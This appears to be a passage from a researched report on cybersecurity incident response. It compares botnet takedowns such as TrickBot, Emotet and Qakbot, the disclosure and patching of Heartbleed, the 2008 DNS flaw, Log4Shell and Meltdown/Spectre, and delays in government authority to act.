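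Two separate operations attacked TrickBot that autumn. From about 21 September, the US military's Cyber Command sent infected machines a file that pointed them to a non-working server address. CrowdStrike saw almost 10,000 downloads of the file but found that TrickBot soon returned to its usual pace, according to TechTarget's *After a brief pause, Trickbot rebounds from takedown efforts*. If each download was to a separate machine, the file reached about one infected machine in a hundred.

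On 12 October Microsoft announced that it had obtained a court order to disable TrickBot's servers and block its operators from renting more. Its case included a new legal argument, that TrickBot infringed the copyright in Microsoft's software code (SiliconANGLE, 2020). Microsoft disabled 62 of the 69 servers it had identified. When the operators tried to add 59 more, Microsoft went back to court and disabled 58 of them, sometimes within three hours of finding one. In total it disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94 per cent, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020).

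That 94 per cent overstates the damage, because infected machines can work without those servers. On 14 October, machines infected with Emotet, a larger botnet run by other criminals, received orders to install TrickBot, according to Intel 471's *That was quick* (2020). TrickBot's operators could therefore get new victims while Microsoft was still trying to disable their old servers. *TrickBot is Dead. Long Live TrickBot!* (Arsene and Tudorica, 2020) describes how the operators also moved some of their servers onto hijacked routers.

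Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims in the eleven months after the operation. Microsoft had aimed only to keep the operators busy until the election, and by its own evidence it succeeded. In *TrickBot Returns with a New Malspam Campaign*, Anderson attributes the botnet's recovery to the lack of arrests.

The operation against Emotet was more thorough. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries took control of its several hundred servers, and police in Ukraine arrested two people. Infected machines regularly fetched updates from those servers, so police replaced the malware there with a file of their own that cut the machines off from the operators. The U.S. Department of Justice put the number of infected computers at about 1.6 million. On 25 April the police file erased Emotet from the machines that still had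 it, which SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put at roughly one million. Ten years earlier the U.S. government had wanted each owner's written consent before it removed Coreflood.

Emotet still came back. On the evening of 14 November 2021, the security blog cyber.wtf (2021) observed machines infected with TrickBot downloading a new version of Emotet. Within weeks, Emotet's activity had reached at least half its January level, by Check Point's measure. Police had removed the malware from the old victims' machines, but this made little difference because some of its developers were free and TrickBot could supply new victims. Emotet had supplied victims to TrickBot in the same way thirteen months earlier.

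In August 2023 the FBI and its partners used the same method on Qakbot, another botnet that criminals used to deliver ransomware. They sent more than 700,000 machines a program that removed the malware, and the U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of almost $9 million in cryptocurrency. They arrested nobody, and Microsoft saw a small new Qakbot campaign that December.

Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinated in May 2024, dealt better with botnets that restore each other because police struck several delivery services in the same week, including TrickBot, IcedID, SmokeLoader and Bumblebee. Researchers saw Bumblebee again that October. Police returned in May 2025 to target botnets including Bumblebee, Qakbot and TrickBot, taking down about 300 servers and 650 domain names and issuing arrest warrants for 20 people. A third round in November 2025 removed more than 1,000 servers,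 and Greek police arrested the main suspect behind a program called VenomRAT. In a separate action in May 2025, Microsoft seized about 2,300 domain names used by Lumma, a password stealer found on 394,000 computers, but Lumma was active again within weeks.

| Operation | Infected machines | Channels seized | Arrests or charges | First sign of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, February 2010 | 70,000–80,000 addresses | 277 domains, peer-to-peer links | none | none by March 2011 |
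| Rustock, March 2011 | about 1 million | over 100 servers, over 1,500 domains | none | none in the following months |
| Coreflood, April 2011 | hundreds of thousands | 5 servers, 29 domains | 13 unnamed defendants | none reported |
| DNSChanger, November 2011 | about 500,000 | the criminals' DNS servers | 7 charged | none reported |
| GameOver Zeus, May 2014 | 500,000–1 million | peer-to-peer network, generated domains | 1 charged, not caught | 6 weeks, on a tiny scale |
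| TrickBot, October 2020 | over 1 million | 120 of 128 known servers | none | 2 days |
| Emotet, January 2021 | 1.6 million | several hundred servers | 2 arrested | nearly 10 months |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | over 700,000 | 52 servers | none | under 4 months |
| Endgame, May 2024 | several botnets | over 100 servers, over 2,000 domains | 4 arrested | about 5 months (Bumblebee) |

The completeness of the seizure explains these differences better than arrests do. TrickBot, where some servers always survived, recovered fastest. Waledac and Rustock stayed down without any arrests, and Emotet returned despite two. The money operators could earn by starting again probably mattered too. Ransomware made a delivery network far more valuable in 2021 than a spam network had been in 2011, and by then a gang could pay a competitor to rebuild its network.

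### Measuring how much a takedown missed

Most of these results come from the people who ran the operations. Nadji and colleagues, from two universities in Georgia and the security firm Damballa, devised an independent check using passive DNS, a record of which domain names led to which IP addresses on a given day. Their data came from a large North American internet provider.

The researchers start with the domain names in the court order and look up every IP address those names pointed to in the week before the takedown. They then find all the other names that pointed to the same addresses, reasoning that criminals reuse servers because servers cost more than names. Some of these names belong to innocent sites on a shared host, so the researchers discard very popular sites and pick out the names that known malware contacts and those that an automated reputation system rates as suspicious.

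They also run samples of the malware on test machines while pretending that its domain names no longer exist or its servers refuse connections. If a sample tries many more addresses in a long run than in a short one, it probably has a name generator or a peer-to-peer backup. This test was right for 97 per cent of 595 samples whose behaviour they already knew.

To score a takedown, they divide the median number of successful daily lookups of the suspect names by the median for the names that the defenders seized:

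improvement ratio = median lookups (suspect names) / median lookups (seized names).

A ratio above 1 is a sign that the defenders left busy malicious domain names alone. The researchers calculated the ratio for three Microsoft operations from 2011 and 2012.

| Takedown | Ratio for names that malware contacts | Ratio for names with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, a spam botnet | 0.91 | 5.69 |
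| Zeus, an earlier relative of GameOver Zeus | 0.98 | 3.92 |
| 3322.org, a Chinese naming service that the Nitol botnet used | 13.82 | 18.96 |

The clearest result is for 3322.org, where names known to serve malware received almost 14 times as much traffic as the names Microsoft diverted to its sinkhole. The Kelihos takedown looks nearly complete by the first measure, but new variants appeared soon afterwards. The malware had a peer-to-peer backup, which may have helped the botnet recover. The ratio measures only what defenders missed during the week of the takedown, so it cannot predict whether the operators will infect new machines.

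The figures for bad reputation are less reliable. Much of the Kelihos figure came from one malicious name that the researchers could not tie to the botnet. When they repeated the Zeus analysis with another organisation's DNS records, the ratio fell from 3.92 to 1.01, which would mean that Microsoft had missed almost nothing. The two sets of results disagree on this ratio, although the researchers call them largely consistent.

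The researchers then tested 45 botnets that Damballa was tracking in April 2013. Of these, 25 had no backup, 17 had a fixed list of spare names or addresses, and three had a name generator or a peer-to-peer backup. They thought defenders could disable all but those last three through domain names alone. That was optimistic even in 2013. Lemos (2013) reported in *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says* that Kelihos, Citadel and Zeus had all returned after takedowns.

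### Collateral harm and accountability

Seizing more names may cut off more innocent people. Nadji and colleagues estimate the maximum harm by counting the additional lookups that would fail. If Microsoft had blocked every name that shared a server with the 3322.org malware, about 20.9 million more lookups a day would have failed at that one internet provider, compared with roughly 32,000 for the names it did divert. Most of those extra lookups were surely ordinary traffic. The researchers recommend blocking everything only when the botnet is dangerous enough to justify it.

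In 2014, Microsoft seized domains belonging to No-IP and disrupted legitimate users when its filter failed. No-IP gives fixed names to computers whose IP addresses keep changing, such as home servers and security cameras. Criminals used some of its free names to control two families of malware. On 30 June, Microsoft announced that a federal court in Nevada had given it control of more than twenty No-IP domains, without prior notice to their owner, Vitalwerks. Microsoft meant to divert only the malicious names, but its system did not handle the traffic properly, and No-IP said that millions of its customers' names had stopped working. Microsoft blamed a technical error and began returning the domains within days.

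Microsoft defended its secrecy by arguing that a warning would let the operators escape. This is a good reason not to warn a botnet's operators, and secrecy had worked against Waledac, but the argument is much weaker for a legitimate company that serves other customers. In the settlement on 9 July, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals, and the two companies agreed to disable the malicious names. Vitalwerks had acted as soon as it saw the evidence, so Microsoft could probably have got the same result by sending it the evidence first.

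Notifying hosting companies does not always work, however, and a court order is harder to overlook. Sixteen of Rustock's servers were at Wholesale Internet in Kansas City, whose technology chief told Krebs on Security that he had never heard of the botnet before the marshals arrived. Shadowserver and Spamhaus, an anti-spam group, said they had sent the company several reports in the previous six months.

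Mark Rasch, a former computer crime prosecutor, objected to the Rustock raids for a different reason. He argued that trademark law treats a hard drive like a box of counterfeit goods, even though the drive may hold many people's private data. He wanted a separate legal procedure for botnets, with privacy protections.

Nadji and colleagues found weaknesses in the supervision of the takedowns they studied. The courts had sealed all the orders. The 3322.org order covered names "later determined to be associated with malware activity", which left Microsoft to decide which names qualified. In the Zeus case, Microsoft's sinkhole was receiving traffic before the date in the order and from names the order did not list, and Microsoft seems to have taken names from another group's sinkhole. The researchers propose a procedure like ICANN's for trademark disputes over domain names, in which independent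 arbitrators decide quickly and cheaply. It would give defenders one place to coordinate and a neutral check on their lists. But the trademark procedure gives the owner of a name notice and a chance to reply, so a version for botnets would need a way to act first and hear objections afterwards, with a quick remedy for bystanders such as No-IP's customers.

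## How was Heartbleed repaired, and who was warned first?

Website owners repaired Heartbleed by installing a corrected copy of OpenSSL, and the largest sites did so within two days. Far fewer owners replaced the encryption keys that the flaw might have exposed. Google found the flaw and patched its own servers before it told OpenSSL's maintainers. A handful of other companies also heard early, but almost everyone else learned of the flaw at the same time as the attackers.

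Heartbleed was a bug in software on millions of servers, with no command channel for defenders to seize. Each server's safety depended mainly on how soon its owner could patch it, so it mattered who knew about the bug before OpenSSL disclosed it on 7 April 2014.

### A false length

OpenSSL encrypts the traffic between browsers and websites whose addresses begin with https. Either end of the connection can check that the other is still there by sending a "heartbeat", a short message labeled with its length. The other end sends the message back.

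OpenSSL did not check the stated length of a message against its actual length. An attacker could send one byte and give its length as 65,535, and the server would reply with that byte followed by about 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in its memory. The attacker couldn't choose what came back but could repeat the request indefinitely, and the requests left no trace that would later show the server's owner what had leaked. The Morris worm also exploited an unchecked length, in fingerd, but that flaw caused the program to write too much into memory rather than read too much from it.

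Ordinary websites did not need heartbeats, because their connections already had another way to tell whether the other end was there. OpenSSL nevertheless included them by default from March 2012, according to *The Matter of Heartbleed* by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, the fullest study of the flaw. To switch them off, a site's owner had to rebuild OpenSSL from its source code.

### Why a patch was not enough

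The patch makes OpenSSL discard any heartbeat whose stated length is greater than its real one. This prevents further leaks but doesn't protect data that has already leaked. The most serious loss would be the server's private key, the secret number a site uses to prove its identity. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, set a public challenge to find out whether attackers could steal one. According to lecture notes from NYU, they could do so by searching the leaked memory for strings of the right length.

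A site's certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular key belongs to that site. After patching, a careful owner had to create a new key, get a new certificate for it, and ask the authority to revoke the old certificate. Without revocation, anyone who had stolen the old key could go on impersonating the site until the old certificate expired. Users then had to change their passwords, which might also have leaked.

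### Who knew before 7 April

Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the flaw on or before 21 March 2014, the day Google made its own patch. Google told OpenSSL about it on 1 April. Mark Cox of OpenSSL recalled in the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* that Google said it had already notified "some infrastructure providers under embargo", without naming them.

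About a day later Codenomicon, a Finnish security-testing firm, found the same flaw independently. It told Finland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-FI), which planned to contact OpenSSL first and other vendors afterwards. NCSC-FI did not reach OpenSSL until 7 April. Codenomicon had meanwhile prepared its publicity. It registered heartbleed.com on 5 April, according to a record that Solar Designer (2014) posted to a security mailing list.

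| Date in 2014 | Who learned of the flaw | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March or earlier | Google | its own research |
| by 31 March | CloudFlare | probably Google |
| 1 April | OpenSSL | Google |
| 2 or 3 April | Codenomicon | its own research |
| 3 April | NCSC-FI | Codenomicon |
| by 4 April | Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies | someone in the OpenSSL community |
| before 7 April | Facebook | undisclosed |
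| 6–7 April | Red Hat, then SuSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux | OpenSSL, then Red Hat |
| 7 April | Yahoo, Amazon's cloud service, Cisco, Juniper, Ubuntu and nearly everyone else | OpenSSL's announcement |

OpenSSL had meant to publish on 9 April. Cox also worked for Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, and the company learned of the flaw late on 6 April. The next morning a Red Hat employee in India emailed the Linux distributors' private list, giving no details but offering them to anyone who asked. *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed* (bennyboy64, 2014), which summarises a newspaper timeline, reports that Ubuntu, Gentoo and Chromium asked, but only after he had gone to bed.

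That afternoon NCSC-FI's report reached OpenSSL. Because two groups had found the flaw, the maintainers feared that attackers might have found it too, and they made it public about two hours later. This timeline comes from *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Perez, 2014), a message by a member of Debian's security team, who complained that nobody had tried to coordinate anything until "crash mode was activated".

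CERT/CC's formula for how long a secret lasts covers only leaks by the people who know it. There is no evidence that anyone leaked Heartbleed. The embargo ended because somebody else found the flaw, and that risk grows with time even if everyone keeps quiet. Some readers of the newspaper's timeline doubted that two groups could independently find a two-year-old mistake within two weeks. Another reader pointed out that a flaw in Apple's encryption software had become public in February and had prompted many researchers to look for others.

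### Was the early warning fair, and was the early release wise?

Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called Google's conduct "quite unethical" and said it should have told OpenSSL first. The security analyst Patrick Gray thought it reasonable for Google to repair its own servers before telling anyone. Google reportedly had around a million of them. Durumeric and colleagues found that Google had begun switching off heartbeats at least 12 days before the flaw became public.

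Under CERT/CC's usual order of notification, OpenSSL would have heard first. Google already had a patch, so there was less reason to tell OpenSSL first, but only OpenSSL could distribute a patch to everybody. OpenSSL heard nothing for the first 11 of the 17 days between Google's patch and publication. Google's need to protect its users can explain some of that delay, but not why other companies heard before OpenSSL's maintainers did.

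Jussi Eronen of NCSC-FI thought OpenSSL should have kept the flaw secret a little longer so that more sites could patch first, though he admitted that telling more people would have made a leak more likely. Traffic records that Durumeric and colleagues checked afterwards support him to some extent. The records came from three research networks and a decoy server, covered parts of 2012 and 2013 and the first months of 2014, and showed no attempt to use the flaw before 7 April. The first attempt came about 21 and a half hours after the release. The records rule out widespread scanning in those periods but not a few careful attacks. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw for two years, which the agency denied.

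OpenSSL's maintainers had none of this evidence on 7 April. Publishing was a defensible choice, because the flaw had been discovered twice in two weeks and a Finnish agency was about to notify more vendors. But it hurt the owners and distributors who could have used two more days to prepare. Yahoo, which had no warning, was still vulnerable 22 hours later.

### How quickly owners patched

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning 48 hours after Heartbleed was disclosed. They sent servers a heartbeat with a stated length of zero. Vulnerable servers replied with only random padding, so the test exposed nobody's data. The scanner sometimes missed vulnerable servers when a test timed out, so their counts are slightly low.

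By then many owners had already patched, so the researchers estimated how many sites had been vulnerable at the start. Of the sites with encryption among the million most visited, 60 per cent still supported heartbeats, and 91 per cent of those ran web-server programs known to use the vulnerable code. If all of those had been vulnerable, the upper limit was about 55 per cent (0.60 × 0.91). For a lower limit, the researchers used an earlier survey in which 32.6 per cent of sites supported newer encryption standards, which OpenSSL had added in the same version as heartbeats. Of those sites, 72.7 per cent ran the affected server programs, which gives about 24 per cent (0.326 × 0.727). Codenomicon's widely repeated figure of 66 per cent was the combined market share of two server programs, and many sites running them were never vulnerable.

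At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable to Heartbleed at first. Five were still vulnerable after 22 hours, and within 48 hours every site in the top 500 had patched. Among the top million, 11.5 per cent of sites that supported encryption were still vulnerable on 9 April. That share fell to 3.1 per cent by 4 June, with very little progress after the first two weeks.

Ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained more than half of the servers still vulnerable on 9 April. When three small hosting companies patched many of their machines on 22 and 23 April, the share of vulnerable servers across the whole internet fell from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent in a day. A few companies could therefore make a large difference, much as registries could against Conficker, though only for the machines they ran. The researchers also found 74 kinds of affected devices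 and software packages, including printers, firewalls, security cameras and a till system for pizza shops. Such devices made up 56 per cent of the vulnerable machines they found on 24 April, and many of their owners probably had no patch to install.

### Keys and certificates

Site owners were much worse at replacing certificates than at patching. In the month after publication, 73 per cent of the servers that had been vulnerable on 9 April received the patch, but only 10 per cent of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates. Of the sites that did, 14 per cent kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave them no protection, and only 19 per cent revoked the old certificate. At most about one vulnerable site in fifty therefore installed the patch, replaced its certificate using a new key and revoked the old one.

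Those were the slower owners, since the most careful had finished before the scans began. But among all the encrypted sites in the top million, only 4 per cent revoked a certificate between 9 and 30 April. Another study, *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014), found that owners were also slow to act on certificates that require stricter identity checks. Weeks after Heartbleed became public, they had not replaced 67 per cent of the vulnerable ones and had not revoked 88 per cent.

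Durumeric and colleagues compared the response to Heartbleed with the response to a 2008 fault in Debian's version of OpenSSL that had made its keys easy to guess. Server owners patched Heartbleed faster but replaced certificates more slowly. The Debian keys were certainly unsafe, whereas a key exposed to Heartbleed might never have leaked, and many owners apparently decided to risk keeping theirs.

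Revocation was also expensive. Browsers check lists of revoked certificates, and when CloudFlare revoked all its customers' certificates, one authority's list grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. CloudFlare estimated the extra traffic would cost about $400,000 a month. StartCom, an authority that issued certificates for free, still charged to revoke them.

### An experiment with warnings

Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether telling owners about their vulnerable machines would help. They left out devices that owners probably could not patch, then looked up the abuse-complaint address for each remaining network. They found contacts for about 150,000 machines and divided the contacts at random into two groups. They emailed one group on 28 April and the other on 7 May, with a list of vulnerable machines and a guide to repairing them.

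After eight days, 39.5 per cent of the contacts in the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8 per cent of those who had not yet received an email. The emails very likely caused this 47 per cent relative increase, because contacts were assigned to the groups at random. The measure is lenient, however, because it counted a contact as soon as one machine on its list was safe. The second group caught up after receiving its emails, and both groups levelled off at about 57 per cent.

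More than three-quarters of the contacts never replied to the emails, but 59 per cent of those who didn't reply had patched something within three weeks. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed and done some repairs. To explain why some machines were still vulnerable, they most often said that their own scans had missed the machines or that they did not control them. The emails may have worked mainly by telling people exactly which machines still needed repair, which general publicity could not do.

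### The DNS repair of 2008

Six years earlier, vendors had kept a flaw in the domain name system secret for more than three months and released their patches on the same day. The flaw, found by Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, let attackers make name servers give out false addresses.

When an internet provider's server looks up a name, it accepts the first reply with the right ID number, one of 65,536. An attacker can send forged replies, trying to guess the number before the real answer arrives. The server then stores that answer for a time, so the attacker normally has to wait before trying again. Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking for names that did not exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. The server had no stored answer for any of them, so each request gave the attacker another chance. One successful forgery could redirect all of google.com.

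If an attacker can send 100 forged replies before each genuine one arrives, each attempt succeeds with probability 100/65,536, or 0.15 per cent. At one attempt a day, the attacker would need about 454 days for an even chance of success. Kaminsky could make attempts one after another, and his test attacks took as little as ten seconds.

The repair made servers send each query from a randomly chosen port, a number that the reply must also match. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a case study by a member of CERT's staff, gives the number of usable ports as about 2^14. An attacker then has to guess one of 2^30 combinations, or about a billion, which raises the 454 attempts to more than seven million. This made the attack much slower but did not remove the weakness.

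Kaminsky called Paul Vixie, whose Internet Systems Consortium made the most widely used name-server software. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) reports that Vixie understood within a minute and told him never to describe the flaw over a mobile phone again. Kaminsky also told the US government's response team immediately, Securosis (2008) reported. On 31 March sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters, some of whom had flown in without knowing what the flaw was. CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors. It first asked, without giving details, who wrote their own DNS software, and later sent the technical explanation. All the vendors agreed to release their patches on 8 July, because attackers could have studied the first patch and used what they learned to attack anyone whose vendor had not yet released one.

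The flaw stayed secret for 99 days after the meeting. In CERT/CC's illustrative calculation, 150 parties would keep a secret 86 per cent of the time, so this was not extraordinary. It helped that nobody else reported the flaw in the meantime.

The DNS group also had an advantage over OpenSSL because its patch did not reveal how the attack worked. Random ports make every kind of forged reply harder, and security researchers had known about forged replies for years. Heartbleed's patch added a length check to one type of message, and anyone who read it could see how to attack an unpatched server. DNS vendors could also prepare in private, and a few internet providers ran the name servers for millions of customers. Some vendors gave large providers such as Comcast their patches early, according to ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008). By August, Kaminsky said, providers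 had protected more than 120 million broadband customers.

Kaminsky wanted to withhold the details for another 30 days, until a conference in August, but the details came out after 13. Some experts had accused him of exaggerating, so he explained the flaw privately to two of them. When another researcher published a guess, a full explanation appeared briefly on the website of the company where one of the two worked. Exploits followed within two days, and Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought in *The DNS Vulnerability* that too many people had known about the flaw for it to stay secret.

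The secrecy also gave administrators less reason to hurry. The patch caused trouble with some corporate firewalls, and administrators had to decide whether to install it without knowing what it prevented. In the networks of organisations that Faber monitored, 62 per cent of name servers were vulnerable when the patch was released and about 25 per cent still were a month later. In the two months after Heartbleed, the share of vulnerable websites fell from between 24 and 55 per cent to 3 per cent. The two groups are too different for an exact comparison, but the carefully coordinated DNS repair does not seem to have reached the last owners any sooner. The main benefit of the coordination was that all the major vendors had patches ready on the first day.

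### Who paid for OpenSSL

Heartbleed also drew attention to how few people maintained OpenSSL. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for it, described the foundation's finances in an essay that Zeus News linked to. The foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its total income, mostly from consulting and support contracts, had never exceeded $1 million in a year. Those contracts paid for particular features or certifications and rarely for reviewing old code. One developer, Stephen Henson, worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six.

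Poul-Henning Kamp, a programmer, calculated in ACM Queue that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time to work on more than half a million lines of code. At the foundation's consulting rate of $250 an hour, it would buy eight hours.

In the first week after Heartbleed, about 200 people gave roughly $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. The foundation was also short of developers, and already had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. To attract more developers, it needed income regular enough for them to leave other jobs.

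It is also unclear whether more maintainers would have caught the mistake. Durumeric and colleagues thought that a code review would probably have found it, but Marquess noted that OpenSSL's team had reviewed the code and missed it. He wrote that "the mystery is why it hasn't happened more often". The companies and agencies that depended on OpenSSL also missed the mistake for two years.

On 24 April, 17 days after Heartbleed became public, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and eight other companies as founding backers. Five more joined in May. According to Linux Foundation (2014), the first grants went to OpenSSL, to OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote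 machines, and to the Network Time Protocol, which sets computers' clocks. OpenSSL got two full-time developers and a security audit.

The initiative was supposed to find important projects before they failed. It had raised about $5.5 million for three years, according to eWeek (2015). That averages a little over $100,000 a year from each of its 17 corporate backers, less than a good engineer's salary. In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative into the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also works on security tools, training and common standards.

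### Log4Shell

OpenSSF was just over a year old when Log4Shell appeared. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a component that other programs use to keep records of what they do. Log4j could look up information on another server if a recorded message contained an instruction to do so. An attacker who got the right text into a record, for example by typing it into a form, could make the program fetch malicious code and run it.

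On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the software's volunteer maintainers. Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many products used Log4j, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. The maintainers began work on the fix in public on 29 November. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly hidden exploit, and Apache released its upgrade the next day, earlier than planned. The security company may have worked out the flaw from a test version of the fix, but the board could not confirm this. Five days after the flaw became public, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. By the end of December, owners had needed to upgrade up to three more times because of further flaws.

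The Log4j flaw dated from July 2013, nine months before Heartbleed was disclosed, when the maintainers accepted a feature that a user had proposed. The board concluded that an expert reviewer could have spotted the danger then, but the volunteers had no money for one. Money raised after Heartbleed came too late to prevent the flaw, but an audit of existing code might have found it. Funding agencies and companies would first have had to choose Log4j from thousands of components, and logging software is a less obvious choice than encryption software.

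Finding the flaw earlier would still have left the same repair to do. Apache had no list of Log4j's users, and many did not know they had it, because it was inside other products. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The board found fewer successful attacks than many experts had predicted, but expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

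## Were the coalitions faster than governments?

Private groups usually acted first, but often only because they had heard first. Companies that knew of a flaw sometimes did not tell officials. In other cases, officials knew as much as anyone but lost days or weeks working out who was allowed to act. Those delays are the better test of whether governments are slow, because a government cannot be blamed for reacting late to a flaw nobody told it about.

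The table gives the first step each side took to protect other people's machines. It adds one new case, Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors.

| Emergency | First private step | First official step | What only one side could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 3 November, 5:58 a.m.: Berkeley posts a fix | 3 November, 11:30 a.m.: the Defense Communications Agency closes gateways | The agency cut off the military network |
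| Year 2000 | no common starting date | 1996: Congress holds its first hearing | Owners repaired their code; Congress limited their legal risk |
| Conficker, 2008–09 | 23 October 2008: Microsoft's patch; 28 January 2009: the defenders' mailing list | mid-March 2009: US-CERT joins the list | Registries blocked the names; police arrested the sellers of fake antivirus software |
| Waledac, 2010 | February: Microsoft sues | 22 February: a judge orders 277 names disconnected | The court compelled the registry to act |
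| Heartbleed, 2014 | 1 April: Google tells OpenSSL | 3 April: Finland's cyber security centre takes a report; 8 April: US public alert | OpenSSL released the patch for everybody |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 14 March: Microsoft's patch | March: NHS Digital alerts English trusts | Microsoft wrote the patch; prosecutors charged a suspect |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18 | June 2017: researchers tell the chipmakers | 3 January 2018: US-CERT learns of the flaws from their publication | Chipmakers and software firms wrote the updates |
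| TrickBot, 2020 | 12 October: Microsoft announces its court order | about 21 September: US Cyber Command sends infected machines a file | The court let Microsoft disable rented servers |

The private step came first in six of the eight cases, but two of those comparisons mean little. A judge could not rule on Waledac until someone filed a lawsuit, and NHS Digital could not tell hospitals to install a patch that Microsoft had not yet written. The labels "private" and "government" are also rough, since Peter Yee, who posted the first warning about the Morris worm, worked at NASA.

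TrickBot is the clearest case of a government moving first, though the military's file probably reached few of the infected machines.

### Permission to scan

The US government lost time over Heartbleed even after it knew about the flaw. Phyllis Schneck, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told a Senate committee that federal officials did not learn of the flaw until 7 April, the day OpenSSL published it (Schneck 2014, *Testimony of Dr. Phyllis Schneck*). The department, which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, issued a public alert in less than 24 hours.

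The department then wanted to scan the agencies' websites for the flaw, but no law clearly allowed this. Larry Zelvin, who ran its operations centre, told the U.S. House of Representatives that his staff had to get permission from well over 100 agencies. Schneck said this sometimes took "five to six precious days", according to FedTech's *New Guidance Gives DHS Clear Authority to Scan Government Networks* (2014). University researchers, who needed less permission to test a federal website, had meanwhile begun scanning popular websites 48 hours after the flaw was published.

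The agencies' lawyers had some reason to hesitate. The department's powers rested on memos and a patchwork of laws, and Schneck told Federal News Network that the lawyers did not know whether the department was supposed to be scanning. In May 2011, three years before Heartbleed, the administration had asked Congress to settle the question.

Once the scans began, agencies repaired their machines quickly. The department scanned about 15.5 million addresses 11 times and reported that vulnerable cases fell from 270 to about two in less than three weeks. About 3 per cent of the popular websites that the university researchers scanned were still vulnerable after eight weeks. The two sets of machines are very different, and many agencies had probably patched before the government's count started. Still, the federal effort seems to have come closer to finishing, though it was slower to start, probably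 because the department could tell each agency exactly which machines to repair and then check again.

Six months later, the Office of Management and Budget dealt with the question of permission in *Fiscal Year 2014-2015 Guidance on Improving Federal Information Security* (2014), a memo of 3 October. The memo directed the department to scan civilian agencies regularly and allowed it to scan without asking first in an emergency, unless the law forbade it. Every agency had to file a standing authorisation and a complete list of its internet addresses by 14 November. The memo did not cover classified systems or anyone outside the government.

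### Nobody in charge and nobody to call

The White House's *Cyberspace Policy Review* had found in May 2009 that many departments had overlapping powers over computer security and that none had enough authority to settle conflicts between them. Each was responsible for isolating and restoring its own networks. Which department led a response depended on whether the event was a flaw, a crime or a military attack, and the others might never hear of the event.

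Nobody could class Conficker in this way, because nobody knew who had written it. Some analysts suspected a criminal group, and others a foreign state. The reviewers concluded that some departments would not have been ready if the worm had launched an attack on 1 April 2009, even though they had advance warning and instructions. This finding is easier to believe because it embarrassed the government that published it, although the review was partly an argument for a stronger White House role, so one would expect it to stress confusion elsewhere.

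The Conficker volunteers did not know whom to call in the government either, and The Rendon Group recommended an official channel for outside experts to warn officials. The White House review listed about ten groups in which companies and officials already met, and reported that unclear roles and duplicated work frustrated participants.

Jurisdiction caused further delay. According to the review, the law allowed some defensive tools on government networks but not private ones, and others on private networks but not government ones. Nobody had settled whether the government should defend a privately owned power station against an attack over the internet, as it would against an armed attack. Borders added to the problem because an American court order does not bind a foreign registry.

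Secrecy also slowed the flow of information out of government. Officials withheld some of what they knew to protect intelligence sources, and the review found that differing rules on classified material hindered sharing even between departments. This probably explains part of the one-way sharing that the Conficker volunteers complained about.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In 2017 the companies told almost no officials about the processor flaws known as Meltdown and Spectre, so most of them had no chance to respond. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and carrying them out in advance. The guesses leave traces in the cache, a small store of quickly available data. A malicious program can use those traces to work out what is in memory it has no right to read, including passwords and encryption keys. Meltdown and Spectre, the first three published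 flaws of this kind, affected almost every modern processor. Customers who shared a cloud company's machines were most at risk.

Researchers at Google and elsewhere found the flaws independently, and the chipmakers learned of them in June 2017. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally gives vendors 90 days, but it agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 because the repairs were complex. Outsiders noticed that operating-system developers were preparing unusual patches, and the flaws were made public six days early, on 3 January.

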